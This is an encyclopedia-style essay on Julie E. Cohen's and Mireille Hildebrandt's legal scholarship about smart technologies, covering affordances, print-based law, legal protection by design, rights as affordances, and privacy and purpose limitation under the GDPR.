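# Julie E. Cohen and Mireille Hildebrandt on fundamental rights and smart technologies

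## Hildebrandt's argument: smart technologies undermine law built on print

Mireille Hildebrandt is a Dutch lawyer and legal philosopher who has held research chairs in law at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and in the science faculty of Radboud University in Nijmegen. Julie E. Cohen teaches law at Georgetown University in Washington. Her later book *Between Truth and Power* examines the role of legal rights and duties in the move from a market to a platform economy, according to the online review journal Jotwell. Both ask what happens to legal protection once computer systems shape much of the environment in which people live and make choices.

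In *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015), Hildebrandt argued that machine-learning systems endanger a kind of law that depends on printed text. A panel in Brussels discussed the book in 2016, and the journal *Critical Analysis of Law* published a symposium on it in 2017. Roger Brownsword, Ryan Calo, Cohen, Ian Kerr and Charles Raab each wrote a review, and Hildebrandt answered all five in *Law As an Affordance*. Cohen's contribution, *Affording Fundamental Rights* (2017), started from the book and argued that lawyers, who already state rights as liberties and as capabilities, must also state them as requirements on how environments are built.

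### What an affordance is

Cohen and Hildebrandt both borrow the term "affordance" from the perceptual psychologist James Gibson, who developed it in the late 1960s (Diver, 2018). Gibson used it to mean whatever an environment makes available to an animal, "either for good or ill". A card table affords a place to stand to a cat but not to an elephant. The thickness and strength of the table top are properties of the table alone, but whether it affords a place to stand also depends on the animal.

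An affordance therefore depends on the agent as well as the object. Hildebrandt (2017) adds in *Saved by Design?* that it is still not a matter of opinion, because the environment sets limits: a table too weak to hold an elephant will collapse whatever the elephant believes. The design theorist Donald Norman later brought the concept into product design, where he wanted users to see at once what a product is for. In *Affordance*, a chapter for COHUBICOL, the research project on computational law that she led after the book, Hildebrandt instead examines hidden affordances, which a system's provider can use to influence people without their noticing.

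In the same chapter, she applies the concept at two levels, and her argument needs both. Law is part of people's environment and affords them protection. Law in turn depends on what she calls an information and communication infrastructure, such as speech, handwriting, print or networked computers, which affords some kinds of law and hinders others. If the infrastructure changes, the protection people get from law may change too, even if no legislature has repealed a statute.

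### Systems that act on their predictions

Hildebrandt uses "smart technologies" to mean systems that learn from data, predict behaviour and act on the prediction, often unnoticed. She opens *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* with short stories about a fictional woman, Diana, whose surroundings are full of such systems. Jewell (2016), in a review with the same title, credits the stories with sparing the argument from the fast-changing details of actual products. Hildebrandt then ranks technologies by how smart they are, from algorithms that follow a fixed sequence of steps to "complete agents" that adapt to an environment and survive in it. She is mainly concerned with systems that can anticipate what people will do. She argues that they have a "mindless agency", meaning that they act on the world and on us without being conscious of doing so. In *Smart technologies* (2020) she still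 describes technologies "with a mindless mind of their own".

Hildebrandt illustrates this with A/B testing in *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* (2016). A website's operator prepares two versions with a small difference, such as the colour or position of a button. Software shows each version to half of the visitors, records what they click, and keeps the version that produces more purchases before testing another small change. Each round has little effect, but the process is automatic and can continue indefinitely, so the site gradually changes towards whatever makes visitors respond. Visitors do not learn that they took part in an experiment, and the method works without anyone understanding why one version does better. Hildebrandt expected it to spread to physical surroundings as homes, vehicles and hospitals went online, and she named the manipulation of voting preferences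 among its possible uses. She uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's word "onlife" for the resulting condition, in which the line between online and offline no longer means much.

Hildebrandt argues that smart technologies put privacy, identity, autonomy, non-discrimination, due process and the presumption of innocence at risk. If police profile people for crimes they have yet to commit, those people become suspects before they have done anything to justify suspicion. Systems that sort people by predicted health or credit risk may treat them differently for reasons that no one has examined. Due process also suffers because people cannot object to a decision they don't know was made. An environment that adjusts itself before a person chooses can remove options the person has not yet considered. For this reason, Hildebrandt regards privacy as a condition of self-determination and, Jewell reports,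 as a public good that democracy needs. She proposes, among other things, a right to co-determine how machines "read" us.

She draws up this list without starting from existing statutes. In Jewell's account, she does so because current legal rules may not match what is at stake, so a lawyer who begins with them may overlook the injury. As a result, much of this part of the book is speculative. A/B testing was common when she wrote, but the Diana stories were invented, and her expectations about homes and hospitals were forecasts.

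### What print gave to law

So far Hildebrandt has treated technology as something for law to regulate, as plenty of legal scholars had done before. The more unusual part of the book concerns a technology that law already depends on, the printed page. Lawyers seldom think of print this way, but Hildebrandt traces much of what they value in modern law to it.

A rule that exists only in speech depends on the speaker and on the memory of those who heard it. Writing makes the rule independent of both, so anyone who can read it may invoke it against the ruler who issued it. Hildebrandt calls this externalisation. Print multiplies identical copies, allowing one stable text to address a whole population of strangers in general terms. These strangers cannot ask the author what the words meant. They have to interpret the text, and they will disagree, so somebody must have authority to settle the matter.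 *Legal Protection by Design* explains, with extracts from Hildebrandt's book, that written law in this way makes contestation possible and final decisions necessary. As legal texts accumulate, lawyers must also sort them into codes, case law and commentary, which makes law more abstract and systematic.

All this is slow, which Hildebrandt counts as a virtue. She places "hesitation, doubt and consideration" at the heart of law. Jewell lists externalisation, reach and complexity among the book's seven "hallmarks" of print-based law, and notes that Hildebrandt contrasts the lawyer's hesitation over the meaning of a rule with the certainty that computation requires. Ambiguity in a rule, which an engineer might see as a defect to remove, is often a citizen's only chance in a dispute with a ministry or a large company, because the citizen can argue for another reading and a court has to hear the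 argument.

Hildebrandt bases this argument on a view of law's purpose that she takes from the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch. In this view, law serves justice, legal certainty and purposiveness, meaning its usefulness for policy goals. These aims conflict. Legal certainty requires a judge to apply the rule as it stands, even where justice in the particular case would require an exception. In the *Legal Philosophy* that Hildebrandt cites, Radbruch set out these contradictions without resolving them, and she too would rather keep the tension. Like the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, she holds that a society copes with it by maintaining institutions in which people can contest a decision and still obtain one.

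In the symposium, Kerr's *The Devil Is in the Defaults* approached the same material through the book's idea of "shifting defaults". Human memory is a natural default, and writing shifted it by adding to what people could remember unaided. Kerr argued that defaults are of paramount importance to the book's thesis that smart technologies endanger law's present mode of existence, even though readers could easily take defaults for a minor topic.

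### What computation may take away

Computation challenges this kind of law from two sides. From outside, law that relies on public texts and public hearings faces systems that steer people invisibly. A statute addresses everyone in the same words, but a profiling system can in effect apply a different rule to each user, and most users have no way to find out which rule applied to them.

The other pressure comes from law itself moving into software. Hildebrandt distinguishes code-driven law from data-driven law. In code-driven law, a program executes the rule and can force a person to act, as when a contract on a blockchain pays out automatically once certain conditions hold. This combines writing the rule, applying it and judging disputes about it, which constitutional states keep apart, into a single operation. Data-driven law relies on software that predicts how a court would decide. It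 supplies an outcome without giving arguments, so a losing party has nothing to rebut. In her 2016 article, Hildebrandt wrote that lawyers work with meaning and action, while data-driven systems work with information and behaviour.

Hildebrandt has two answers to the objection that perfect enforcement seems like an improvement: if a speed limit is a good rule, a world in which nobody can break it seems better than one in which many do. First, she agrees with Brownsword that a norm counts as law only if people can disobey it; a "law" that leaves no such room is discipline or administration. Second, she denies that legal norms can apply themselves. Someone has to decide whether a case falls under a rule, and if a program seems to skip that step, someone only made the decision earlier and out of sight. The second answer is stronger, because a reader who rejects her definition of law can still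 want to know who made the decision and where to challenge it.

Hildebrandt's argument does not depend on machines remaining limited. In 2015 she quoted a Google researcher's remark that computers would find irony hard, and warned against taking comfort from it. She wrote that people who deny that computers can think may turn out to be wrong, because the meaning of "thought" may change until it fits what computers do. Better software may make it more tempting to hand legal judgment to software.

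So far, Hildebrandt's central claim is only that we cannot assume the protections of printed law will carry over to computation, not that computation must destroy them. This is hard to dispute, and it puts the burden of proof on lawyers who believe their existing techniques will cope. But it shows only that the protections could be lost, and we cannot judge how likely that is from the history of print alone.

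The modest form of the argument also explains why Hildebrandt rejects the label of technological determinist, though tracing the rule of law to the printing press might seem to invite it. By the rule of law she means a system of checks and balances, with courts in which people can challenge those who govern them. She wrote in 2016 that to afford something is to make it possible, not to cause or determine it. The press made modern law possible, but it took legislators, judges and political struggle to bring it about, and authoritarian governments have printed their statutes too. In her chapter on affordance, she does allow that a technology may come close to determining its effects under some conditions and merely favour them under others. In her reply to the symposium, she also denied being an economic, political or social determinist.

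### Legal protection by design

Hildebrandt's remedy depends on people being able to build infrastructures differently, which they can do if infrastructures make some practices possible without determining them. She does not want to abandon smart technologies, but she does not think law can carry on as before either. Law could gradually become administration, or it could find new ways to do what it did in print.

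Hildebrandt argues from the old maxim that law should be neutral between technologies. Lawmakers want neutral rules partly to avoid holding back particular inventions or writing statutes that soon go out of date. She stresses a third reason, which is to keep a new technology from eroding the substance of a right as a side effect. She calls this compensation. It sometimes requires lawmakers to write rules for that specific technology, so she concludes that neutral law paradoxically needs technology-specific law.

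Hildebrandt calls putting this into practice "legal protection by design". Her book sets three conditions for the way technical systems steer behaviour. First, the effects must comply with law enacted by a democratic legislature. Second, people must be able to resist them, which rules out environments that leave only one course open. Third, people must be able to contest them in court, which rules out regulation that nobody can see.

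The last two conditions separate the proposal from techno-regulation, in which technology itself regulates conduct, by intent or by accident. In its strictest form, code simply enforces compliance. To take an example that is not Hildebrandt's, a manufacturer could build a car that cannot exceed the speed limit. A driver taking an injured child to hospital could not speed, and would never have the chance to justify doing so in court. A different car could warn her, let her override the warning and record that she did so. Both cars have the legislature's speed limit designed into them, but only the second lets the driver break it and defend herself afterwards, as she could under a printed statute.

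Hildebrandt also distinguishes her idea from "values by design", the practice of building ethical aims into products, because a company can choose its own ethics and later drop them. In her scheme, the values come from fundamental rights and legislation, and the builders of a system must by law respect them. She cites Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires data protection by design, and the then-proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which included duties to build in human oversight and keep logs. Elsewhere she asks for software that outsiders can test, arguing that people cannot contest the output of a system whose workings nobody can examine. She also asks developers to offer more than one way of modelling the same situation.

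In the book, Hildebrandt is much clearer about her goals than about how to reach them. She warns that any attempt to transfer the affordances of print directly to computers is "bound to fail". She says designers would instead have to look for features of computation, in a protocol, an operating system or an app, that can serve a similar function. She calls the search for a method a "vertiginous challenge" to both legal scholarship and computer science, and leaves most of it to be done.

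## Cohen's argument: rights also depend on how environments are built

Cohen accepts Hildebrandt's account of smart technologies, which she says "continually, immanently mediate and preempt our beliefs and choices". She calls the questions this raises "meta-institutional" because they concern the conditions under which legal institutions can work at all. She has doubts about Hildebrandt's conclusions for the rule of law, but her essay is mainly about fundamental rights. She argues that lawyers have always stated these rights incompletely, and that smart technologies have exposed the gap. Lawyers could overlook it more easily with places like streets and meeting halls, which change slowly, than they can with software that adapts to each user.

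### Liberties and capabilities

Rights are most familiar as liberties. The state must not, for example, censor a newspaper, imprison a critic or break up a meeting. A claimant identifies the interference and asks a court to stop it. This works well against an overbearing government but does little for people who lack the means to use their freedom. A woman who never learned to read cannot study at university, even if no law keeps her out.

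The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the idea of capabilities to deal with this problem. In 1985, Sen asked what it means to be well off. According to *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI models and human rights, he treated income, goods and legal rights as means, and asked whether people can turn them into a life they have reason to value. Capability theorists distinguish what a person does, a "functioning", from what she can do. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) illustrates the distinction with fasting. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the first could choose to eat.

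Rights understood as capabilities require resources and education as well as freedom from interference. Sen and Nussbaum differ over how to select the capabilities that matter. Sen declined to fix a list and left the choice largely to public discussion. Nussbaum started from the "bare minimum" that human dignity requires and listed ten central capabilities. Her version is easier to turn into legal entitlements, because a government can check whether each citizen has reached the minimum.

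Cohen thinks this is incomplete, because even people who are free from interference and have plenty of resources act in surroundings that make some things possible and others impossible. She therefore proposes a third form, rights as affordances, which sets requirements for how physical and digital environments are built and run. In *Freedom and Affordances of the Net*, the legal sociologist Christoph Graber quotes her description of these conditions as prerequisites for the "freedoms and capabilities that people in fact enjoy".

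### Five countries with freedom of association

Cohen distinguishes the three forms by imagining five countries that all recognise freedom of association and could have identical constitutions.

A country that bans gatherings of more than twenty people infringes a liberty in the ordinary way. A citizen can sue, and if the court strikes down the ban, people can meet the next day.

Citizens of a country with no ban on public gatherings may still be too poor to gather. They may be unable to pay the fare, rent a hall or give up an evening's wages. A court looking for interference would find none, but the citizens lack the capability to gather, which better pay or public transport could supply.

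Cohen then imagines a country with neither the ban nor the poverty, where physics makes it impossible to build a room larger than three metres square. Such a room holds eighteen people at two per square metre, so indoors the country's citizens face about the same limit as people living under the ban. But they have no official to sue, and no grant would buy them a larger hall. This case isolates the environment as a condition of the right, but it is limited because no one can have a duty to change physics.

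In the country whose public spaces are made of a cheap material that records speech, people did choose that material. Citizens there can hold meetings of any size, but a strike committee may prefer not to meet where the walls record what it says. The builders may have chosen the material for its price, without wanting to silence anyone. Graber (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Affordances and Fundamental Rights*, cites a study of Wikipedia use that found a similar "chilling effect" after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet.

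The last country has privatised its public space, so the problem there is who has a duty to respect freedom of association. The owners can charge for entry, exclude a group they dislike or forbid certain topics. If a citizen complains, a court will tell her that freedom of association binds the state, and that the state has done nothing to her.

The last two cases most resemble life online, where people often talk on platforms that companies own and the software keeps a record by default. Together, the examples show that people can have a liberty in law and still be unable to use it. This is not yet a reason to add a third form of rights, because a capability theorist could also object to the small rooms and the recording walls.

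### Segmented markets for credit and work

Cohen also applies the three forms to credit and employment markets that sort people into segments. Suppose a lender's software shows one applicant a loan at 7 per cent and another only loans at 25 per cent. The second applicant never learns of the cheaper loan. An employer's software may similarly show a vacancy to some people and not others.

A lawyer who thinks in terms of liberties would ask whether anyone interfered with the applicant's rights, for example whether the lender discriminated by race or sex or used her data without consent. If the software used no forbidden characteristic and she had clicked "I agree", her complaint would probably fail.

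In terms of capabilities, what matters is whether she can get credit and work on adequate terms and has the education to understand an offer. A government might subsidise loans or teach people about interest rates. That could help her a great deal, but once she was above the minimum, this approach would not obviously require the lender to change its software.

Treating rights as affordances would mean examining how the market is built. It would matter whether applicants can find out that other offers exist, whether they can discover which segment the software has put them in and get out of it, and how much they must disclose before they can take part. These questions also affect the applicant with the 7 per cent loan, since the same system decides what she sees and could reclassify her next month. A legislature that took this approach might require lenders to publish their full range of rates,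 or to let applicants challenge their classification.

### Whether capabilities already include affordances

A capability theorist might reply that the theory already includes Cohen's point. Sen counted surroundings among the factors that determine what people can do. *HEARSAYBENCH* draws on him to argue that social, environmental and personal conditions can limit the exercise of formal rights.

Capability theorists call such conditions "conversion factors" because they affect how well someone can convert a resource into a real opportunity. *CARE* (2026), a framework for evaluating chatbots on sexual and reproductive health, applies the idea to software. A woman may have access to a chatbot, but stigma or limited health literacy may still prevent her from making an informed decision. The framework also covers how design features and patterns of interaction shape users' capabilities. On this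 approach, the size of a room or the material of a wall is also a conversion factor.

Cohen denies that affordances can be folded into capabilities in this way. She says that capabilities set a minimum threshold, while affordances concern what a system requires and permits everyone to do. The recording walls are the strongest example in her favor, because they would record every citizen even if all of them had money, leisure and education far above any reasonable minimum. Fire regulations similarly require a public hall to have enough exits whoever uses it, and no one has to show that they personally would have been trapped.

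This argument works better against Nussbaum than against Sen. Nussbaum begins with a minimum, but Sen can compare how much freedom people have without setting one. He could count the recording walls as a loss of capability for the whole population, including its richest members. Graber also reports that Cohen wants lawyers to factor affordances into the capabilities approach, which would make little sense if the two were unrelated. Cohen's claim is more convincing if it is about capabilities as legal entitlements, which do tend to become minimum guarantees.

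In *Saved by Design?*, Hildebrandt calls affordances and capabilities "two sides of the same coin". She combines Gibson's concept of affordances with Sen's point that people need skills as well as opportunities. Reading, for example, requires both literacy and access to texts, such as through a library. Hildebrandt adds that new technologies often distribute affordances unevenly, because some groups are better able than others to understand and act on them.

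This unevenness complicates Cohen's formula. If affordances depend on the agent, a system cannot offer the same affordances to everyone. It can impose the same conditions on everyone, as when a lender requires all applicants to be scored, even though the results differ from person to person. Cohen's argument depends only on those shared conditions, but a court that considered only them might miss the people they harm most.

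The two positions are compatible as descriptions of people's situation, since nothing in Cohen's essay requires her to deny that environment and ability work together. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for AI policymakers, similarly distinguishes individuals' internal capabilities from opportunities in the external environment, and addresses how an AI system affects each. Hildebrandt's COHUBICOL chapter on affordance also aligns the concept with Sen's capabilities, though she planned to explore it "in counterpoint" to them as well.

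The disagreement matters in practice when someone has to formulate a legal claim. A person who claims a capability has to show what she lacks, and the usual remedy is to provide it, often at the state's expense. A person who makes a claim about an affordance can instead show what the system requires or prevents, and ask for a change in its design. In the credit example, the first claim might lead to a subsidised loan and the second to different software. Lawyers therefore have reason to keep Cohen's distinction even if Hildebrandt is right that the two ideas describe one relationship.

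In practice, Cohen's proposal is similar to Hildebrandt's legal protection by design. Both would impose duties on the people who build systems, and Hildebrandt would make companies liable if they fail to invest in safer design. Cohen, however, would include the requirements in our understanding of the right itself.

But we cannot decide which requirements to write from affordances alone, because every environment prevents countless things. Rooms three metres square rule out both indoor tennis and trade union meetings, but only the loss of the meetings raises an issue of fundamental rights. To explain why, Cohen has to appeal to the value of association, which lawyers already recognise as a liberty and capability theorists as part of a decent life. We can use her third form to find obstacles to a right, but she still needs the older forms to explain what the right is for.

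### Private power

Cohen's example of a country with privatised public space raises a problem that she leaves largely unsolved. She observes that private companies design and control almost all smart technologies, while most legal systems treat fundamental rights as a defence against the state. She calls the idea of rights as affordances "an effective starting point" for discussing companies' human rights obligations. Graber credits her realism and says her approach "has great merits", but remarks that she does not develop this important argument further.

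The omission matters because restating a right does not change whom it binds. If a constitution restrains only public authorities, the owner of a privatised square can ignore the right under any of the three forms. Courts have partly worked around this limit. In the United States, the state action doctrine extends constitutional duties to private actors who perform a public function or are closely tied to government. Under the European legal theory of "horizontal effect", fundamental rights can apply between private parties. Cohen would need to build on doctrines like these or rely on legislatures to impose the duties.

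*How the Law Learns in the Digital Society* (Graber 2021) gives an example of what companies can do without any public authority. A copyright statute permits the buyer of an e-book to make a private copy, but the publisher's digital lock prevents her from making one. Graber applies the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between being obliged to do something and being under an obligation to do it. The lock obliges the reader to go without a copy, because she has no choice, but she is under no legal obligation to do so. The publisher has in effect taken away a permission that the legislature gave her.

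Graber's own solution starts from the function of fundamental rights, whereas Cohen starts from their form. He draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued in 1965 that modern society depends on keeping spheres such as politics, law, science, religion and the economy distinct. Each sphere can expand until it threatens the independence of the others. In this theory, fundamental rights are institutions that protect individuals and whole spheres of communication from such expansion. They developed as a defence against the state because the state was the chief danger in the eighteenth century. If large platform companies are now the danger, fundamental rights must protect against them to serve the same function.

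Graber thinks that tort law, criminal law and data protection law can handle individual complaints against platforms, so he does not conclude that individuals need new fundamental rights against them. His main concern is collective damage, for instance if personalised feeds undermine the independence of political debate. He therefore proposes a "freedom of the net" that would protect the internet as an institution. It would prohibit hidden interference with communication and keep the network open to new services.

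He seems too confident in ordinary law, at least for cases like Cohen's segmented markets. An applicant can hardly sue over a cheaper loan that she never knew existed, and she may find it hard to prove what the difference cost her. Her case also doesn't fit easily under a right designed to protect public debate, because thousands of people may pay too much without any harm to political discussion. Cohen's approach addresses this kind of injury more directly, although it leaves open who should be held responsible for it.

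Graber's theory also has difficulty with private power. The closest precedent he finds is a 2008 decision in which the German Constitutional Court protected people's expectation that the information systems they rely on will keep their integrity. But the decision covers only acts of the state. Luhmann's theory can explain why the protection ought to cover acts of companies too, but a court would still need a legal basis for extending it. Graber acknowledges that sociologists' findings do not become law until someone restates them in legal terms.

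### What users do with a design

Graber also argues that designers are not the only ones who determine what a technology affords. He follows the anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger, who described a "technological drama" between a technology's designers and the people it affects. Designers try to establish what the technology is for, but users may reinterpret it and sometimes build a rival technology.

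In August 2007 a Twitter user, Chris Messina, suggested marking topics with the # sign so that people could follow a conversation without following each other. He noted that Twitter did not "currently afford" this. Other users took up the convention, which gave people a new way to group their conversations before Twitter built it into its software.

Ad-blocking is a less encouraging example. Users annoyed by advertisements and tracking installed software such as Adblock Plus, and publishers sued the company behind it. The company then offered to let selected advertisements through for publishers that paid it six per cent of their revenues. Some publishers refused and wrote software to shut out people who blocked advertisements. No design lasted long, and the company that had sided with users gained a financial interest in letting some advertisements through.

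Cohen's proposal may therefore need more than a requirement imposed when a system is built. Users and companies will keep changing what the system lets people do, so someone has to keep checking it. Users' freedom to reinterpret a technology may also deserve protection. In Cohen's country with the recording walls, citizens could hang thick curtains, and a law against curtains would then matter as much as the choice of building material.

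Graber recognises that smart technologies reduce this freedom. Users can see hashtags and advertisements, but they often do not know that a platform has applied a profile to them. Platforms also hold the data needed to train a competing system. Graber fears that the drama may stop and that people will see the technology as neutral. We may therefore learn little from his examples of successful users about the systems that worry Cohen and Hildebrandt most.

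Cohen nevertheless expects legal norms to grow out of users' demands. In India, campaigners opposed Facebook's Free Basics, which gave free mobile access to a limited selection of websites. In February 2016 the telecommunications regulator barred providers from charging different rates for data services, which ended Free Basics there. The same year, a US appeals court upheld rules on net neutrality, the equal treatment of internet traffic. But the US regulator repealed those rules in 2017, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its attempt to restore them.

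Cohen was more cautious about such movements in her later work. In *The Future(s) of Fundamental Rights*, a chapter of *Between Truth and Power* (2019), she accepted that organising from below had produced powerful new forms of resistance, but found it far less successful at creating institutions that protect everyone. She also observed that managers, technical experts and optimistic talk of corporate social responsibility were taking the place of the traditional means of enforcing human rights as these weakened. Companies may be willing to discuss human rights on those terms without accepting enforceable duties.

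### Rights in the design of AI systems

Direct discussion of Cohen's essay is hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026, but European lawyers now commonly discuss her subject. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights. Connecting the Dots*, Bassini (2026) describes AI systems as "constitutive elements of the environments" in which fundamental rights operate, which is very close to Cohen's starting point.

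The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is a practical version of the idea. Georgios Pavlidis argued in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (2026) that fundamental rights work in the Act as legal thresholds and procedural triggers throughout the life of an AI system. Rights thus affect how private companies develop and run a system, as Cohen wanted, through legislation that binds them. The Act also blurs her contrast between thresholds and affordances, since a legislature can set a minimum standard for a design as well as for a person's resources.

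Gauci (2025), in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, is much more critical. Drawing on the legal scholars Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag, he argues that the Act presents risk management in the language of rights. If he is right, a company could complete every required assessment while the people affected gained little they could enforce. Cohen's proposal faces the same danger, because engineers and regulators can turn a right into a specification more easily than an affected person can enforce it. Design requirements would therefore need to come with a way for that person to bring a claim.

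## Privacy and data protection as the test case

Cohen tested her idea on privacy because privacy law already has rules about how organisations run their systems. In her 2017 essay, she observed that lawyers usually state privacy as a liberty: the police may not search a home or open letters without good reason. Data protection law instead sets conditions for collecting, using and keeping personal data, even when nobody has intruded on anyone in the ordinary sense. She argued that data protection fits the idea of rights as affordances, and that lawyers who rely on consent to satisfy it confuse it with a liberty. A woman who agrees to a search of her home gives up a liberty, and the search is no longer an intrusion. But if she agrees to a privacy policy, the system behind it works exactly as before, so her consent does not fix any faults in it.

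*Turning Privacy Inside Out* (Cohen, 2019) extends this argument and draws a programme for regulation from it. European scholars disagree over whether data protection is a separate fundamental right or a way to implement part of the right to privacy. Cohen answers "both — and neither", because the two only partly overlap. Data protection also supports freedom of thought and association, and privacy requires more than data protection. She writes that consent belongs to the language of liberty, but "effective data protection is first and foremost a matter of design".

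### Why notice and consent fail

Under notice and consent, a company publishes a description of what it does with personal data and treats a user's agreement as permission. Cohen calls this the main regulatory tool in the United States and an increasingly important fallback in Europe, but says it does not work.

Notices tend to be vague, and they lump together very different practices, such as remembering a user's preferences, building a profile from inferred data and tracking the user across websites and devices. Companies often leave future uses open because they do not know them yet, and then even a patient reader cannot give informed consent. Accurate notices can also mislead, because companies can present true facts in ways that make people click "accept", just as marketers do to make people buy.

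Legislators could require better notices that explain how software processes the data and how this affects users. Cohen thinks this would work only with new tools for auditing the software and more scepticism towards companies' trade secrecy claims. Consumer law would also have to guarantee acceptable service to people who withhold some of their data, which conflicts with the American attachment to freedom of contract. Even then, she suspects that many people, faced with a more complicated decision about an unpredictable future, would simply agree to everything, and the company could then call their consent fully informed.

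Hildebrandt's view of privacy as a public good raises a similar doubt. In her lecture slides *Privacy as the right to an incomputable self* (2021), she asked whether we want people to trade privacy at all. If we do not, their consent is not enough to justify the trade.

### What designers would do differently

Cohen's 2017 essay offered several ways to state privacy as an affordance, including one from Hildebrandt's book, which proposed a right "to co-determine how we will be read" by machines. Cohen thinks it would be dishonest to promise people full control over how they are read, since technologies partly shape who people are, but she says people can expect a say in it. A designer would have to show users how the system has classified them, let them dispute the result, and be able to change the model in response.

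By 2019 Cohen worried that a right to co-determine might revert to individual consent, with each user facing another page of settings. She therefore preferred the term "operational accountability", meaning that organisations answer for how their systems work to the people those systems affect. Those people would often have a say as a group. For example, a union could negotiate over what a scheduling system records about warehouse workers, few of whom could safely refuse to be recorded on their own.

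Cohen's own term, semantic discontinuity, refers to gaps that designers deliberately leave within and between technical systems to give people room for self-determination. The idea reflects her view that relationships and culture shape people from birth, whereas many defences of privacy assume an independent person whom society might interfere with. People also push back and learn from chance encounters, and they can do this more freely if the systems around them are not fully linked. For example, a woman may be cautious at work and outspoken on a political forum, and a system that joined her records from the two places would make it harder for her to keep behaving differently in each.

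A designer would preserve such gaps by putting non-negotiable limits in the code to stop data from passing between certain devices and applications. Cohen suggests that these limits might vary at random. She also draws on "seamful design", which interrupts a smooth process to show people that software is at work and give them a chance to intervene. She notes that the crew in *Star Trek* address their computer as "computer", whereas Siri and Alexa have names and seem to exist for one user alone.

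Cohen does not say how many gaps are enough. Some are plainly harmful, as when doctors at one hospital cannot see the allergies recorded at another. Because disconnection has no value in itself, legislators would have to decide which connections to prevent and give a reason for each.

Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle, in *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), described a more specific technique that Cohen also borrows. They noticed that engineers sometimes make a system slow or wasteful on purpose to protect a value such as fairness or trust. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 millionths of a second to counteract the side effects of high-frequency trading. An iPhone locks its user out for longer each time a passcode is mistyped, which briefly delays the owner but keeps out a thief who needs to try thousands of codes.

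A designer who followed this approach would start with an ordinary technical problem, such as matching buyers with sellers, add protection of the value as a requirement, and accept a slower system as a result. Ohm and Frankle want regulators to impose such designs where the designs protect important values. That would be contentious because people disagree about the values. High-frequency traders, for example, say that IEX is the one acting unfairly. Delay also protects privacy only when the harm depends on speed. A slow database can still contain everything about a person, so desirable inefficiency is at most one way to create the gaps that Cohen wants.

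### The dispute over purpose limitation

The GDPR allows organisations to process personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and restricts later uses that are incompatible with them. This principle, purpose limitation, places a duty on the organisation and does not depend on each person making a good choice. Cohen says it comes closer than other existing rules to what she wants, but thinks its supporters claim too much for it.

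Companies use broad consent clauses to get around data protection, and machine learning can infer data that they do not hold. If a rule forbids a system from using race, the system may infer race from media habits or purchases of hair products. If the rule also forbids worse results for a racial group as a whole, the system may shift the burden to a smaller group, such as black men aged 18 to 25. Checking for racial disparities also requires collecting information about race.

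Rules that permit only certain uses run into similar problems. Cohen imagines a grocery chain that records purchases and may use the records only for compatible purposes, which might include offering coupons for food. The restriction would have to follow the data wherever the chain stored it and cover every inference that anyone might draw. Someone would have to monitor all this processing, so giving people control over their data would require more surveillance. Cohen expects the restriction to fail anyway, because inferences three or four steps removed from the original data are so hard to foresee. Even a permitted coupon can be revealing, since the chain may have to infer who has coeliac disease to offer gluten-free bread to the right customers.

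In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, published in the same journal issue, Hildebrandt (2019) defends purpose limitation. She argues that good machine learning needs the principle, which many people see as an obstacle to it. She starts from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition, in which a program learns if experience improves its performance at a task, according to some measure. For example, a program might learn checkers by playing against itself, with the share of games it wins as the measure. Unless someone specifies the task and the measure, "improvement" has no meaning. Hildebrandt concludes that a purpose belongs in the research design from the start, and that data collected for a different purpose may give unreliable results.

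In one of her examples, researchers trained a system on patient records to help doctors decide which people with pneumonia to send to hospital. The system was accurate on the data but treated asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as signs of low risk. Doctors saw at once that these were signs of high risk. Because doctors routinely sent such patients to hospital, they may have done better than others. The records therefore could not show what would happen if doctors sent these patients home.

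This supports only part of Hildebrandt's conclusion. It shows that people must understand how data came about before they reuse it, but researchers who knew about the hospital admissions might have been able to correct for them. Large language models are harder to reconcile with her view, because their developers train them on text that people wrote for many other reasons, and the models perform well at tasks the writers never had in mind. Each model still needs a training objective, as Mitchell's definition implies. But Hildebrandt's stronger claim, that data collected for another purpose is unfit for a proper research design, no longer looks right as a general rule.

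A clear purpose does not make a system harmless either. A website's A/B tests can have a precise task and performance measure and still manipulate visitors. Hildebrandt accepts that an organisation's purpose in law differs from an algorithm's task. A lender's purpose might be to decide on loan applications, while its algorithm's task is to predict who will miss a payment within a year. Good statistics cannot establish whether the lender's purpose is legitimate. Hildebrandt traces purpose limitation back to the principle of legality, which restrains governments' use of power. That principle is a firmer basis for purpose limitation than the needs of data science.

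### How far Cohen and Hildebrandt disagree

Cohen and Hildebrandt both want to preserve gaps in the flow of data, which Cohen calls semantic discontinuity. In *Primitives of Legal Protection in the Era of Data-Driven Platforms*, Hildebrandt (2018) used Cohen's term and warned that data-driven systems may destroy this discontinuity as they spread into homes, cars and cities. She wanted to "shoot holes" in the continuity they create. She argued that competition, consumer and tort law could not do this alone. People also need effective rights to purpose limitation and to data minimisation, which means that organisations collect no more than their purpose requires, and a right not to be subject to automated decisions without a justification they can contest.

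Cohen and Hildebrandt disagree partly about timing. Cohen's grocery example concerns data that the chain already holds, but Hildebrandt's principles also apply before it collects any. To restock its shelves, the chain needs to know how many loaves it sold, not who bought them. Under strict data minimisation, it would never build the customer profiles, so nobody would have to trace the inferences drawn from them.

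But if the chain says its purpose is to send personalised offers, and the law accepts this, the chain can claim that it needs years of purchase records, and minimisation will do little to stop it. Cohen's approach would let a regulator cap the collection whatever the purpose. Here they do disagree, because Hildebrandt lets the organisation propose a purpose for the law to test, while Cohen wants public rules to limit the flow of data. Cohen has the better argument where companies make money from data, since they have a strong incentive to define their purposes broadly.

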